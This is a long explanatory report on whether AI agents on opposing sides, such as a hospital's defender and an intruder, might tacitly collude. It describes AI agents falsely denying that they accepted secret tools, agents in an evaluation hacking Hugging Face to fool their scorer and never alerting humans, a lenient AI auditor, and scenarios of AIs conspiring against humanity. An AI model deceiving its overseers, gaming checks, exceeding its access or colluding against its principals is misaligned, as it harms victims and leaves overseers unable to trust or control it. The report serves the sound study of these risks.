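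### Newer models and false reports

Zeng and Rudzicz repeated the offers with four models from 2026, again using the rules of Liar's Bar. When the wording was neutral, all four accepted the private channel every time. When the offer called the channel unfair, Claude Opus 5 still accepted it every time, but the other three did so at most 10% of the time. Opus 5 always refused the hints when they were called unfair, so refusal depends on the tool as well as the wording.

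The researchers then asked agents that had accepted a tool whether they had done so. None had been told to hide it. In 72 of 456 cases involving the secret tools, the agent denied accepting, and in 65 of those it also kept the tool. Almost all the denials came when the observer could see only the agent's report. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time under that condition, the two OpenAI models sometimes did, and Opus 5 never did.

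A defending agent that colluded with an intruder would have to deceive the hospital, and this test suggests that some current models would give a false report about a secret arrangement without being told to. But giving a false answer in a card game is much easier than hiding an arrangement from a security team for months. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting tools that were fair to everyone, so its answers may reflect a general reluctance to admit using tools more than an attempt to protect an alliance.

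### From markets and games to a hospital network

Language-model agents largely remove the objection that collusion takes too long to learn. At one meeting a night, the 195 rounds that Keppo and colleagues report would take a little over six months, compared with more than 2,000 years for Q-learning. In Lee's markets, Claude agents settled on a price within 10 to 15 rounds, or about two weeks at the same pace. The agents needed no special training, so a hospital or a criminal gang could get this behaviour from an off-the-shelf model.

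However, agents acting as sellers can draw on a great deal of writing about price wars and why firms avoid them. Advice to network defenders is presumably mostly about finding and removing intruders, so the same kind of model might be less inclined to hold back as a defender. Researchers could test this by adding a sentence about avoiding escalation to a defending agent's plans and checking whether it then searched less for intruders.

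The hospital's instructions could have a similar effect. Telling an agent not to disrupt the wards is similar to telling a seller not to undermine profitability, which produced the highest prices in the GPT-4 experiment. But the hospital doesn't write the intruder's instructions. When Fish and colleagues paired a cautious seller with an aggressive one, both earned more than they would have under competition, but the aggressive seller undercut the cautious one and earned the larger profit. Cautious wording on the hospital's side could therefore produce a quiet pattern that mostly benefits the intruder.

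A defending agent that joined forces with an intruder would be going directly against its task, and no model in these studies faced that choice. Both sellers gain when prices rise, and their instructions didn't describe the rival as a criminal. Players in Liar's Bar compete for survival, but allies team up against two other players. The nearest equivalent on a network would be two intruders that agree not to expose each other. If an intruder's agent proposed a deal to a defender, it could word the proposal neutrally, and refusals were weakest when the wording was neutral.

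The agents could also observe each other much more clearly than opponents on a network can, and collusion weakened when one seller lost this ability. A hospital's agent would know even less about its opponent, because an intruder that is keeping to a truce can look the same in the logs as one that has left.

Finally, no one lost real money or data in these simulations, and the models may behave differently when something real is at stake. Zeng and Rudzicz found that mentioning an outside evaluator could change a model's choice. With neutral wording, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the private channel every time when the prompt mentioned no evaluator. It refused every time when the prompt mentioned one, even one described as unable to see the decision.

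## Coordination among AI agents in cyber tests and incidents

The card players in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiments colluded through a channel that the researchers had given them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found a channel of their own and used it to organise an attack on a real company. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

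### Who coordinated, and why

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program by exploiting a particular flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues attribute roughly 95% of the agents involved to an unreleased research model and about 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the two models are comparable in scale.

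Most of these agents probably had impossible tasks. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. An agent with such a task couldn't pass honestly, and a trick that worked for one agent would probably work for the others, so they had a strong common interest and almost nothing to compete over.

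Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. They didn't just submit it, because they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI hadn't included any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

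The investigators used AI to label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or other agents' attempts in private data | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
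| Carry out work another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Reset the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents or return a favour | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, but overall, most agents clearly joined to get something that would also help with their own task. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's review, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

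The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had already been in contact with the group for several hours, more than 90% joined in.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to end its own run or risk failing its own task. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for others with little computing budget left and pressing them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another replied that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The reluctant agent then decided to honour its promise, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it went ahead. A different agent agreed to end its run despite having a very large budget left.

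These sacrifices seemed small to the agents, many of whom thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer to their task. If Wijk and colleagues are right about the scorer, that belief was false, and some agents gave up a pass they could have had. Others were more careful. The agent that first proposed one of the riskier experiments dropped its own version minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its score too great.

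These agents mostly helped without asking for anything in return. The investigators found only a few explicit trades and didn't notice agents free-riding on others' work. This cooperation differs from the truces in repeated games, where each side holds back because the other might retaliate.

OpenAI traces the habit to training. It trains its models to divide up work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they also began to cooperate through improvised channels. Training then rewarded this cooperation. Wijk and colleagues add that agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. An agent trained only to beat intruders would have had less opportunity to learn this habit. But a hospital's defending agent might well run on a general-purpose model that has learned it, and an intruder's agent could then try to pose as a collaborator. We can't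 tell from the incident whether that would work.

The incident fits one of the three versions of the claim, coordination among agents on the same side. Copies of two models coordinated explicitly and worked against OpenAI's evaluators and an outside company, but they made no deal with an opponent. The incident may not meet the payoff definition of collusion, which requires every member of the group to gain. Agents that wrecked their own runs didn't gain, and during the week under investigation the group never found a general way to fool the scorer it imagined.

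The group also had trouble controlling its members. Coordinating agents assigned work, and any agent could ask the others to wait or veto a plan. Agents often complied, but some ignored requests to wait, and one announced a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Such a group would struggle to keep a truce with a defender, since one member acting without the others' agreement could break it.

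### Agents that refused

At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part. Others refused only particular steps. One avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that had suggested the email obeyed. Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did.

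The investigators found no agent that alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. This gives a hospital that runs several defending agents less reason to hope that an honest one would expose the rest, since an agent can refuse to join in without reporting the others.

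The agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its standard product instructions and software could cut agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. The company ran these tests on its own models, so the figure needs outside confirmation. If the figure is right, ordinary customers' agents are much less likely to behave this way, though a criminal gang would have no reason to keep the safeguards.

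### Who bore the cost

Hugging Face suffered most of the known damage outside OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also used credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and attacked one other outside service. The agents also compromised parts of the research infrastructure of OpenAI, their own principal.

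A principal can have evidence of coordination among its agents for weeks without recognising the danger, as happened at OpenAI. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents communicating through an improvised channel. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system. It shut the system down, made repairs and resumed cyber testing two days later. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped how significant the agents' communication was.

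### When one AI agent reviews another

The closest thing to collusion between opponents occurred during the investigation. An auditor is supposed to work against the agent it audits, at least where that agent has something to hide. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts to read, most of them extremely long, so they delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack.

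Some of the resulting summaries were too lenient. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound more worrying than it was, because the other attacking agents had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have too.

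Wijk and colleagues report that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't see either reviewer lie outright and have no specific evidence that either understated the deception on purpose, but they say they might not have noticed if Sol had lied to them.

Unreliability could explain much of this. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators suspect that Sol may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were, which it would be unlikely to do if it were protecting them. A useful test would give the same transcripts to an unrelated model, and give Sol transcripts from another company's agents. If Sol were lenient only towards copies of itself and its close relatives, that would suggest some kind of favouritism.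 If it were lenient towards all agents, the cause would more likely be a general tendency to accept an agent's own account.

Neither result would amount to a deal, because the reviewed agents had finished their runs and couldn't return a favour, and no one has identified anything the reviewers stood to gain. But a principal that relies on such a reviewer still gets an account that is too lenient. If a hospital used one agent to audit another, the auditor might excuse the other's failures from the first day, without learning over many nights that leniency benefits it. A defending agent that believed an intruder's harmless-looking labels could help the intruder in the same way.

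### How far to trust the investigation

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for the outside analysis and restricted it to events between 7 and 13 July. The formal window began on 26 June, but almost all the material the investigators read came from that week. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

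OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited the investigators to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

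In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argues that the team was far too small, that its scope was far too narrow, and that using one of the involved models as the analyst would fail badly if AI models were scheming together. Another argues that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and the investigators need the company's goodwill for future access. A third blames ExploitGym for setting so many impossible tasks, which are known to encourage cheating, and wants developers to stop using it.

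The criticism about scope is fair, but the evidence on which agents took part is better than one might expect. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after their first visit, and their transcripts went from covering about 30% of the relevant activity to a little over 90%. They could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the final set, though six of those links were less direct.

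The evidence on motives is weaker because it depends heavily on Sol's reading of the transcripts. The investigators also had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers. So they couldn't rerun the test without the unsolvable tasks, or without other agents to talk to, to see which had caused the attack.

### Other cases in 2026

In a separate episode in the spring, agents used a German-language programming wiki to share more than 15,000 posts about dodging restrictions and covering their tracks, according to The Jakarta Post's *When AI stops asking permission* (2026). *AI agents conspired to hack into networks and steal data* (Tucker, 2026) reports on an experiment in which agents with difficult missions forged identities, escaped their test environments and tried to cover up what they had done. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,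 METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, though that count isn't limited to agents working together.

None of these reports describes an attacking agent and a defending agent dealing with each other, and no such case appears to have been in the news up to September 2026. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Few organisations let an agent run their defence without people, so there have been few opportunities. It could also go unnoticed, because two opponents that had merely learned to go easy on each other would leave no messages like the tens of thousands the Hugging Face attackers left for investigators to find.

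## Human opponents who settled at the expense of others

Nobody has reported an attacking agent and a defending agent going easy on each other, but human opponents have done so. In the First World War, opposing soldiers in the trenches often spared each other against their generals' orders. In cybersecurity, people whom victims trusted to help them have made secret deals with the attackers.

### Truces in the trenches

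The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, treats the quiet parts of the Western Front as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between opposing battalions. He takes the history from a 1980 book by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who collected diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of Britain's 57 divisions. In Axelrod's account, a battalion did better in the short run by shooting to kill, whatever the other side did, because this weakened an enemy it might soon meet in a major battle. But both battalions preferred a quiet front to one where each kept killing the other's men for little gain.

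For the generals, the war was close to zero-sum. The Allies expected Germany to run out of men first, so they counted equal losses as progress. The battalions, however, had a lot to gain from holding back. Similarly, the hospital and the criminal gang want opposite things, but their agents can both score better on a quiet night.

Some truces began by accident after the front stopped moving in 1914. Both sides fetched their rations after dark, and nobody fired at that hour. Heavy rain made attacks almost impossible, and sometimes the quiet continued when the weather improved. Soldiers also arranged truces by shouting or signalling, but commanders easily suppressed these, court-martialling several soldiers and punishing whole battalions. Unspoken restraint was harder to stop. It spread from certain hours to longer periods, and neighbouring units copied it.

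The soldiers still had to look aggressive to their commanders, so they fired regularly and harmlessly. One British gun fired at seven every evening and always hit the same spot, and some Germans crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. The gunners' accuracy also showed what they could do if provoked. German snipers showed their own accuracy by shooting at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it.

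When one side broke a truce, the other often hit back two or three times as hard. A British soldier wrote that his unit seldom used rifle grenades because the Germans returned three for every one. These exchanges usually died down, partly because many shots missed and the side that had broken the truce chose not to escalate again. The pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulation also punished briefly and then returned to their old prices. Soldiers could also explain that a breach was not their doing. After a salvo interrupted one truce, a German from a Saxon unit climbed onto his parapet, apologised and blamed the Prussian artillery.

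Battalions rotated about every eight days, and each rotation could have ended a truce. But the departing soldiers told their replacements what the two sides had come to expect of each other. The artillery also threatened the truces, because it was less exposed to retaliation and so had less reason to hold back. The infantry gave the artillery's observers treats and asked them not to start trouble.

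Headquarters could not tell who was shooting to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever its commanders wanted proof of a patrol. Raids eventually ended the truces. In a raid, between ten and two hundred men attacked an enemy trench with orders to kill or capture the soldiers in it. A unit could not fake a raid, because it would have prisoners to show if the raid succeeded and casualties if it failed. Commanders also decided how strongly to retaliate, so retaliation no longer died down. British commanders had started the raids mainly to show the French that they were doing their share, and hadn't planned this effect.

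### Why the truces lasted

The truces lasted because the same units stayed opposite each other, could see and respond to a breach, and worked for commanders who could not measure their effort. In the formula for lasting restraint, the first two conditions correspond to high chances of meeting again and of noticing cheating. Only the third condition reliably holds on a hospital network, where the hospital can't easily measure how hard its agent is looking for intruders.

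Andrew Gelman, writing for Good Authority, thinks Axelrod was wrong to model the trenches as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and notes that the political scientist Joanne Gowa made the same point in 1986. One doubtful assumption is that shooting was always the better short-term choice. A soldier who fired might give away his position, and killing one more enemy did little for his own chances in a later battle. If holding fire was already the safest choice, a quiet front didn't depend on threats of retaliation. But the threefold retaliation suggests that threats did matter, at least for grenades. Similarly, a defending agent that rarely searches may be responding to the intruder's restraint, or may just be avoiding a penalty for disruption.

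It is also hard to say who lost from the truces. Both high commands thought the truces sapped morale, but if the war was zero-sum, restraint can't have hurt both sides' chances of winning. The truces helped Germany if the Allies were right about attrition, but otherwise the raids may have killed many men without any benefit.

### Uber's payment to its hackers

In the cyber cases, defenders exchanged messages with attackers and paid them. Joseph Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company over an earlier data breach. In November 2016 he testified to the FTC. Ten days later he learned that hackers had broken in again through the same weakness, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation* (2023). They had taken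 about 57 million records of users and drivers. *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion in the case, adds that the hackers downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of some 600,000 people.

Sullivan and his colleagues tracked the hackers down. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws. In return, they agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement, which falsely stated that they hadn't taken any. Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, that the hackers had signed, but he hid the breach from the FTC and from Uber's general counsel. When a new chief executive took over in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The new chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

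A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, or concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions, and the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June shows the justices declined to hear his appeal. Uber paid $148 million to settle with the 50 states and avoided prosecution by agreeing to help prosecute Sullivan, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Settles 2016 Hacking Case With DoJ*.

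Of the three cyber cases, this one most resembles the hospital's. The FTC and much of Uber's management could judge Sullivan only on the breaches they heard about, so hiding one protected his record. The drivers lost the chance to watch for misuse of their licence numbers. They may have gained from the promise to delete the data, but Sullivan could have sought that promise and still told the FTC. But Kalanick knew about the agreement, so Sullivan wasn't simply an employee betraying his principal.

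The Ninth Circuit also rejected Sullivan's argument that the agreement made the hack legal after the event. The judges warned that such a rule could encourage extortion, because hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and insist on immunity as part of the deal.

### Recovery firms that secretly paid

Ransomware locks a victim's files until someone pays. *The Trade Secret*, Dudley and Kao's 2019 investigation for ProPublica, examined two American data-recovery firms that claimed to offer victims an ethical solution. The firms typically paid the ransom and charged victims extra. The evidence on one firm, Proven Data, came partly from a former employee and an FBI affidavit, and is quoted in Slashdot's *Firms That Promised High-Tech Ransomware Solutions Almost Always Just Pay the Hackers*. ProPublica also traced four payments from Proven Data's Bitcoin wallet to the attackers, according to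 Dark Reading's *Two Ransomware Recovery Firms Typically Pay Hackers* (2019). The other firm, MonsterCloud, sometimes paid without telling its clients.

The security researcher Fabian Wosar tested such firms by playing both the victim and the attacker. He invented ransomware and asked several firms for help, giving each a ransom note with a unique ID. Route Fifty's *Ransomware decryption firms uncovered as frauds* (2019) reports that they all claimed they could unlock files that nobody could have unlocked without the attacker's help. The imaginary attacker then received anonymous emails offering to pay. Wosar used the IDs to trace the emails to the firms, including MonsterCloud and Proven Data.

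Proven Data's chief executive said the firm had paid the operators of the SamSam ransomware strain at its clients' direction, and that it was now "completely transparent" about ransom payments. MonsterCloud's chief executive said its methods were a trade secret and that it didn't mislead clients. ProPublica's *Sting Catches Another Ransomware Firm Red Mosquito Negotiating With Hackers* includes both replies and describes a similar test of a third firm.

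The attackers named a price, and the firm paid it and added its own fee, which required no elaborate conspiracy. Many clients were probably better off than if nobody had paid, because they got their files back. But clients who didn't know about the payment couldn't choose whether to fund criminals, or bargain over the real price. Taxpayers could lose too, because some victims were public bodies whose money may have ended up with criminals in countries such as Russia and Iran, as beSpacific's *Firms That Promised High-Tech Ransomware Solutions Almost Always Just Pay the Hackers* notes.

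### A negotiator on both sides

Angelo Martino negotiated with ransomware gangs for clients of the American company DigitalMint. From April 2023, operators of the BlackCat ransomware paid him for confidential information about five clients' negotiating positions, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that this information included how much the clients' insurance would cover. American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators* reports that the five clients paid $75.25 million in ransoms, though nobody can know how much less they would have paid an attacker without inside information.

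This case fits the payoff definition of collusion well because Martino and BlackCat both gained at the clients' expense. DigitalMint says it knew nothing about Martino's crimes.

Martino also worked with Kevin Martin, another DigitalMint negotiator, and Ryan Goldberg, who managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia, to attack other companies with BlackCat's software. A medical company paid them nearly $1.3 million, while four other victims paid nothing, according to CyberScoop. In these attacks, the three men came closer to changing sides than to making a deal with an opponent.

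Goldberg and Martin each pleaded guilty in December 2025 to one count of conspiracy involving extortion (Justice Department, *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple US Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*). They received four-year sentences in spring 2026. Martino pleaded guilty in April and received 70 months in July. Authorities have seized $10 million of his assets, and the court set a hearing for 17 September to decide how much he must repay.

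The cyber cases that reach court are a biased sample. Investigators could prove these deals partly because the parties left contracts, emails or payments, and opponents who held back without an explicit agreement would leave none of these.

### Limits that states observe without a treaty

Governments may also hold back against each other without an agreement. In 1960 Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued that even rivals who deeply distrust each other share some interests, such as avoiding accidental war and not spending money on moves that cancel out. He described how they can reach limits through tacit bargaining, in which each side acts in a recognisable pattern to show which limits it is keeping and looks for similar patterns from the other.

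Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, apply this idea to cyberspace. They support persistent engagement, the US military's strategy of operating continuously against rivals' cyber forces, and expect repeated contact to show each side what the other will tolerate. They consider formal negotiation a poor tool for rivalry short of war. As an example, they note that operatives based in China kept stealing business secrets after a 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to steal them for commercial gain.

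Three months later, in *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) borrowed the strategist Herman Kahn's term "agreed battle" for a fight that both sides keep within limits, even if neither fully understands them. They argue that states have tacitly accepted an upper limit in cyberspace that rules out operations as damaging as an armed attack. Their main evidence is that states have rarely escalated from cyber operations to armed conflict. They acknowledge that the rules below this limit are still unsettled. For example, the United States has not accepted Chinese theft of intellectual property or Russian interference in its elections.

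Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, doubt that this is a stable arrangement. Great powers have mostly avoided attacking each other directly by any means, so restraint in cyberspace may reflect the wider peace. The rivals also want different things and disagree about what counts as a breach. According to US intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 American election partly because he believed the United States was behind the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal. Healey and Snyder add that attacks have not obviously fallen after eight years of persistent engagement.

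Attacks have not fallen, which is good evidence against the promise that constant operations will bring stability, but weaker evidence on whether an upper limit exists. States do seem to stay below one, but each could be doing so because it fears war, whatever its rivals do, and Healey and Snyder accept that limits can hold this way. Better evidence of a tacit bargain would be a case in which one state crossed the limit, another answered in kind, and both then went back below it. There were many such cases in the trenches, but Fischerkeller and Harknett's two essays describe none in cyberspace.

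The two sides even disagree about the Obama–Xi agreement. Healey and Snyder credit American political pressure with one of the steepest drops in hostile activity, and cite reports of a large fall in Chinese theft from officials and the security company FireEye. Both accounts could be right if the theft fell and later rose again. The Atlantic Council (2022) argues that states need open negotiation as well as tacit interaction to reach common rules.

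The upper limit leaves everyone better off than a war would, but companies can still lose their designs and voters can still face foreign interference. If governments became too comfortable with this arrangement, they might do less than they could to defend against such harm.

### When restraint helps outsiders

Restraint is most likely to help outsiders when the attacker stops doing what hurts them. If gangs stopped locking hospitals' systems because they feared a strong response, patients would benefit even without an agreement. They would benefit much less if an intruder became quieter in return for defenders searching for it less often. The intruder would still steal and would keep its access, which it could later use to shut the hospital down or sell to someone who would.

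Secrecy makes a bad deal last longer, because people who don't know about a breach can't protect themselves and regulators can't demand better security. Uber's drivers were in this position for about a year.

Paying a ransom is harder to judge because it can help one group of outsiders and hurt another. Suppose a ransom of £$R$ million restores a hospital's systems quickly and saves the hospital and its patients £$S$ million. Suppose also that each pound paid to the gang funds attacks that do £$h$ of damage to other people. The total effect on everyone except the gang is then

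$$S - R - hR = S - (1+h)R.$$

With $S = 3$ and $R = 1$, the payment does more good than harm if $h$ is below 2. Suppose the hospital's negotiator tells the gang that insurance would cover £2.5 million, and the gang raises its price to match. The hospital and its patients still gain £0.5 million, so the hospital may well pay. But the payment then does more good than harm only if $h$ is below 0.2. Even a hospital that always knew the terms could agree to a settlement that was bad for others.

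### How AI agents differ from soldiers and negotiators

Soldiers in the trenches wanted to stay alive, and Martino wanted money. An AI agent pursues what its training and instructions have made it pursue, which need not include either. A share of the ransom would be a poor bribe for a defending agent with no reason to value money. An intruder's offer to set off fewer alarms might be more persuasive, because that would improve the agent's score. Sullivan, who wanted to keep a breach off his record, is therefore a better guide than Martino to what might tempt such an agent.

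The hospital can also change what its agent gains or loses points for, whereas the generals couldn't stop their soldiers from fearing death. It can record every command the agent runs, but a log full of routine searches could be as misleading as the pieces of German wire.

The law may work less well against an agent's deal than against a person's. To convict Sullivan of misprision, prosecutors had to show that he knew about the hackers' felony. If a hospital's agent secretly made a similar deal, perhaps nobody at the hospital would know enough to be guilty of misprision. The threat of prison also wouldn't deter the agent unless its training had given it a reason to care.

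Soldiers on opposite sides also ate at similar times and suffered in the same rain, which gave them obvious occasions to stop shooting. After a while some came to care about the men opposite, as the Saxon's apology suggests. An intruder's agent and a defending agent share no mealtimes, and once training has stopped, months of quiet nights wouldn't change the underlying model. Notes that an agent keeps between nights could still change its behaviour, though, and they could spread further than a battalion's advice to its replacements. If a supplier shared one agent's notes with every hospital that used its product, the agents at all of them could start with the same habit of searching lightly, even at hospitals whose intruders had never held back.

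## Forecasts and arguments about advanced AI on opposing sides

Some AI researchers expect far more capable AI systems on opposing sides to reason about each other's code and make binding deals without the people they work for. Soldiers in the trenches, by comparison, had to guess the other side's intentions from where its shells landed. Nobody has observed AI systems deliberately settling in this way, so the case for it rests on arguments and written scenarios.

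### Setting AI systems against each other

One proposal for controlling AI systems that people can't outthink is to make them check each other. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds to an optimistic version in the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, which expects a variety of AI systems to recreate the checks and balances of the US constitution. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.)

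Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that playing AI systems against each other stops working once they are capable enough. If 20 superintelligences with different aims share a world with humanity, he expects them to cooperate with each other but not with us, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't join deals that require doing so.

In his example, one system designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second system checks the designs for its human operators and secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants, as long as the checker can verify the commitment. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design. A superhuman checker could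 see that the superintelligence would divide the universe between the designer and the checker, while the human operators would see nothing wrong.

The two systems can collude even if their aims differ, as long as both prefer some outcome to a fight. Suppose each values controlling everything at 1 and being shut down at 0, and people can shut both down. A coin toss for control is worth 0.5 to each, so they gain by working together until people can no longer stop them. Like the lemonade sellers, the two rivals can both gain by cooperating against a third party.

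Critics reply that such an alliance would last only until one partner was strong enough to take everything. They add that a system with unusual aims has no more reason to side with another AI than with people. They also argue that if a few of the 20 systems cared partly about humans, those few might form a coalition with humans. Yudkowsky thinks people would be left out anyway because they can't verify commitments in code. His argument depends heavily on whether AI systems could verify them.

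### Deals between programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied a simple version of such commitments. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

The FlipIt truce shows how much difference this makes. With equal costs, both players earn 0 if they move every two days and 1/4 if they move every four days, but in a single game each is tempted to cheat. Suppose both hand in this program:

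> If the other program is identical to this one, move every four days. Otherwise, move every two days.

Both then move every four days and earn 1/4. If one player hands in anything else, the other moves every two days, and the first can earn at most 0. Neither gains by switching, so the truce is an equilibrium even if the players never meet again. It doesn't depend on the players being patient, and a false alarm can't end it.

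Inspection doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose a player shows the honest program but runs one that cheats, and the other side detects the swap with probability $c$. Undetected cheating earns $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.29, and detected cheating earns 0. Honesty is at least as good when

$$(1-c)\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \le \frac{1}{4},$$

which means that $c$ must be at least about 0.15. The threshold is low because cheating gains so little in FlipIt. If a successful cheat could win everything, and the deal was worth half of everything, inspection would have to catch at least half of all cheats.

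Requiring identical programs is fragile, since one extra space in either program would start a full contest. Later researchers proposed sturdier rules, such as having a program cooperate if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. But today's AI agents are much harder to inspect than a two-line program, because their behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody can read reliably, as well as on their instructions and notes.

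Opponents on a network also have reasons to hide their code. A hospital's agent that had read the intruder's program could use it to recognise the intruder. The intruder also runs on machines the hospital doesn't control, so it could show the hospital different code from what it runs. Yudkowsky suggests that sufficiently advanced systems could reason about each other's probable code without an exact copy, but no one has shown that this would be reliable enough to support a deal between enemies.

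### Two endings to AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Rival AI systems make a deal in both of the scenario's endings.

In the first ending, the United States keeps racing. By 2028 its most advanced system, Agent-5, and China's DeepCent-2 are each pursuing different aims of their own, but they agree to support each other against humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries respond with a huge build-up run by the AI systems. In 2029 the two governments sign a peace treaty that the systems proposed. Both countries replace their AI with Consensus-1, a successor that the two systems designed together. It is supposed to want both nations to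 flourish, but it actually serves the systems that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

In the second ending, OpenBrain slows down, discovers that an earlier model has been deceiving it, and builds a loyal system called Safer-4. DeepCent-2 offers Safer-4 a deal without the Chinese leadership's knowledge. The two agree to divide the resources of space, with most going to Safer-4, and write a decoy treaty for the public. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy.

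So a settlement can betray a principal even if only one of the agents is disloyal. Safer-4 does what its principal wants, but the Chinese side loses because DeepCent-2 doesn't do what the Chinese side wants.

The two systems don't trust each other in either ending, so Kokotajlo and colleagues explain how they could enforce a deal. Each country gradually replaces its chips with new ones that can run only the treaty-keeping AI. If one side broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. Cheating later would be even riskier because the treaty-keeping systems would hunt for hidden data centres.

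### A guard that lets the thieves in

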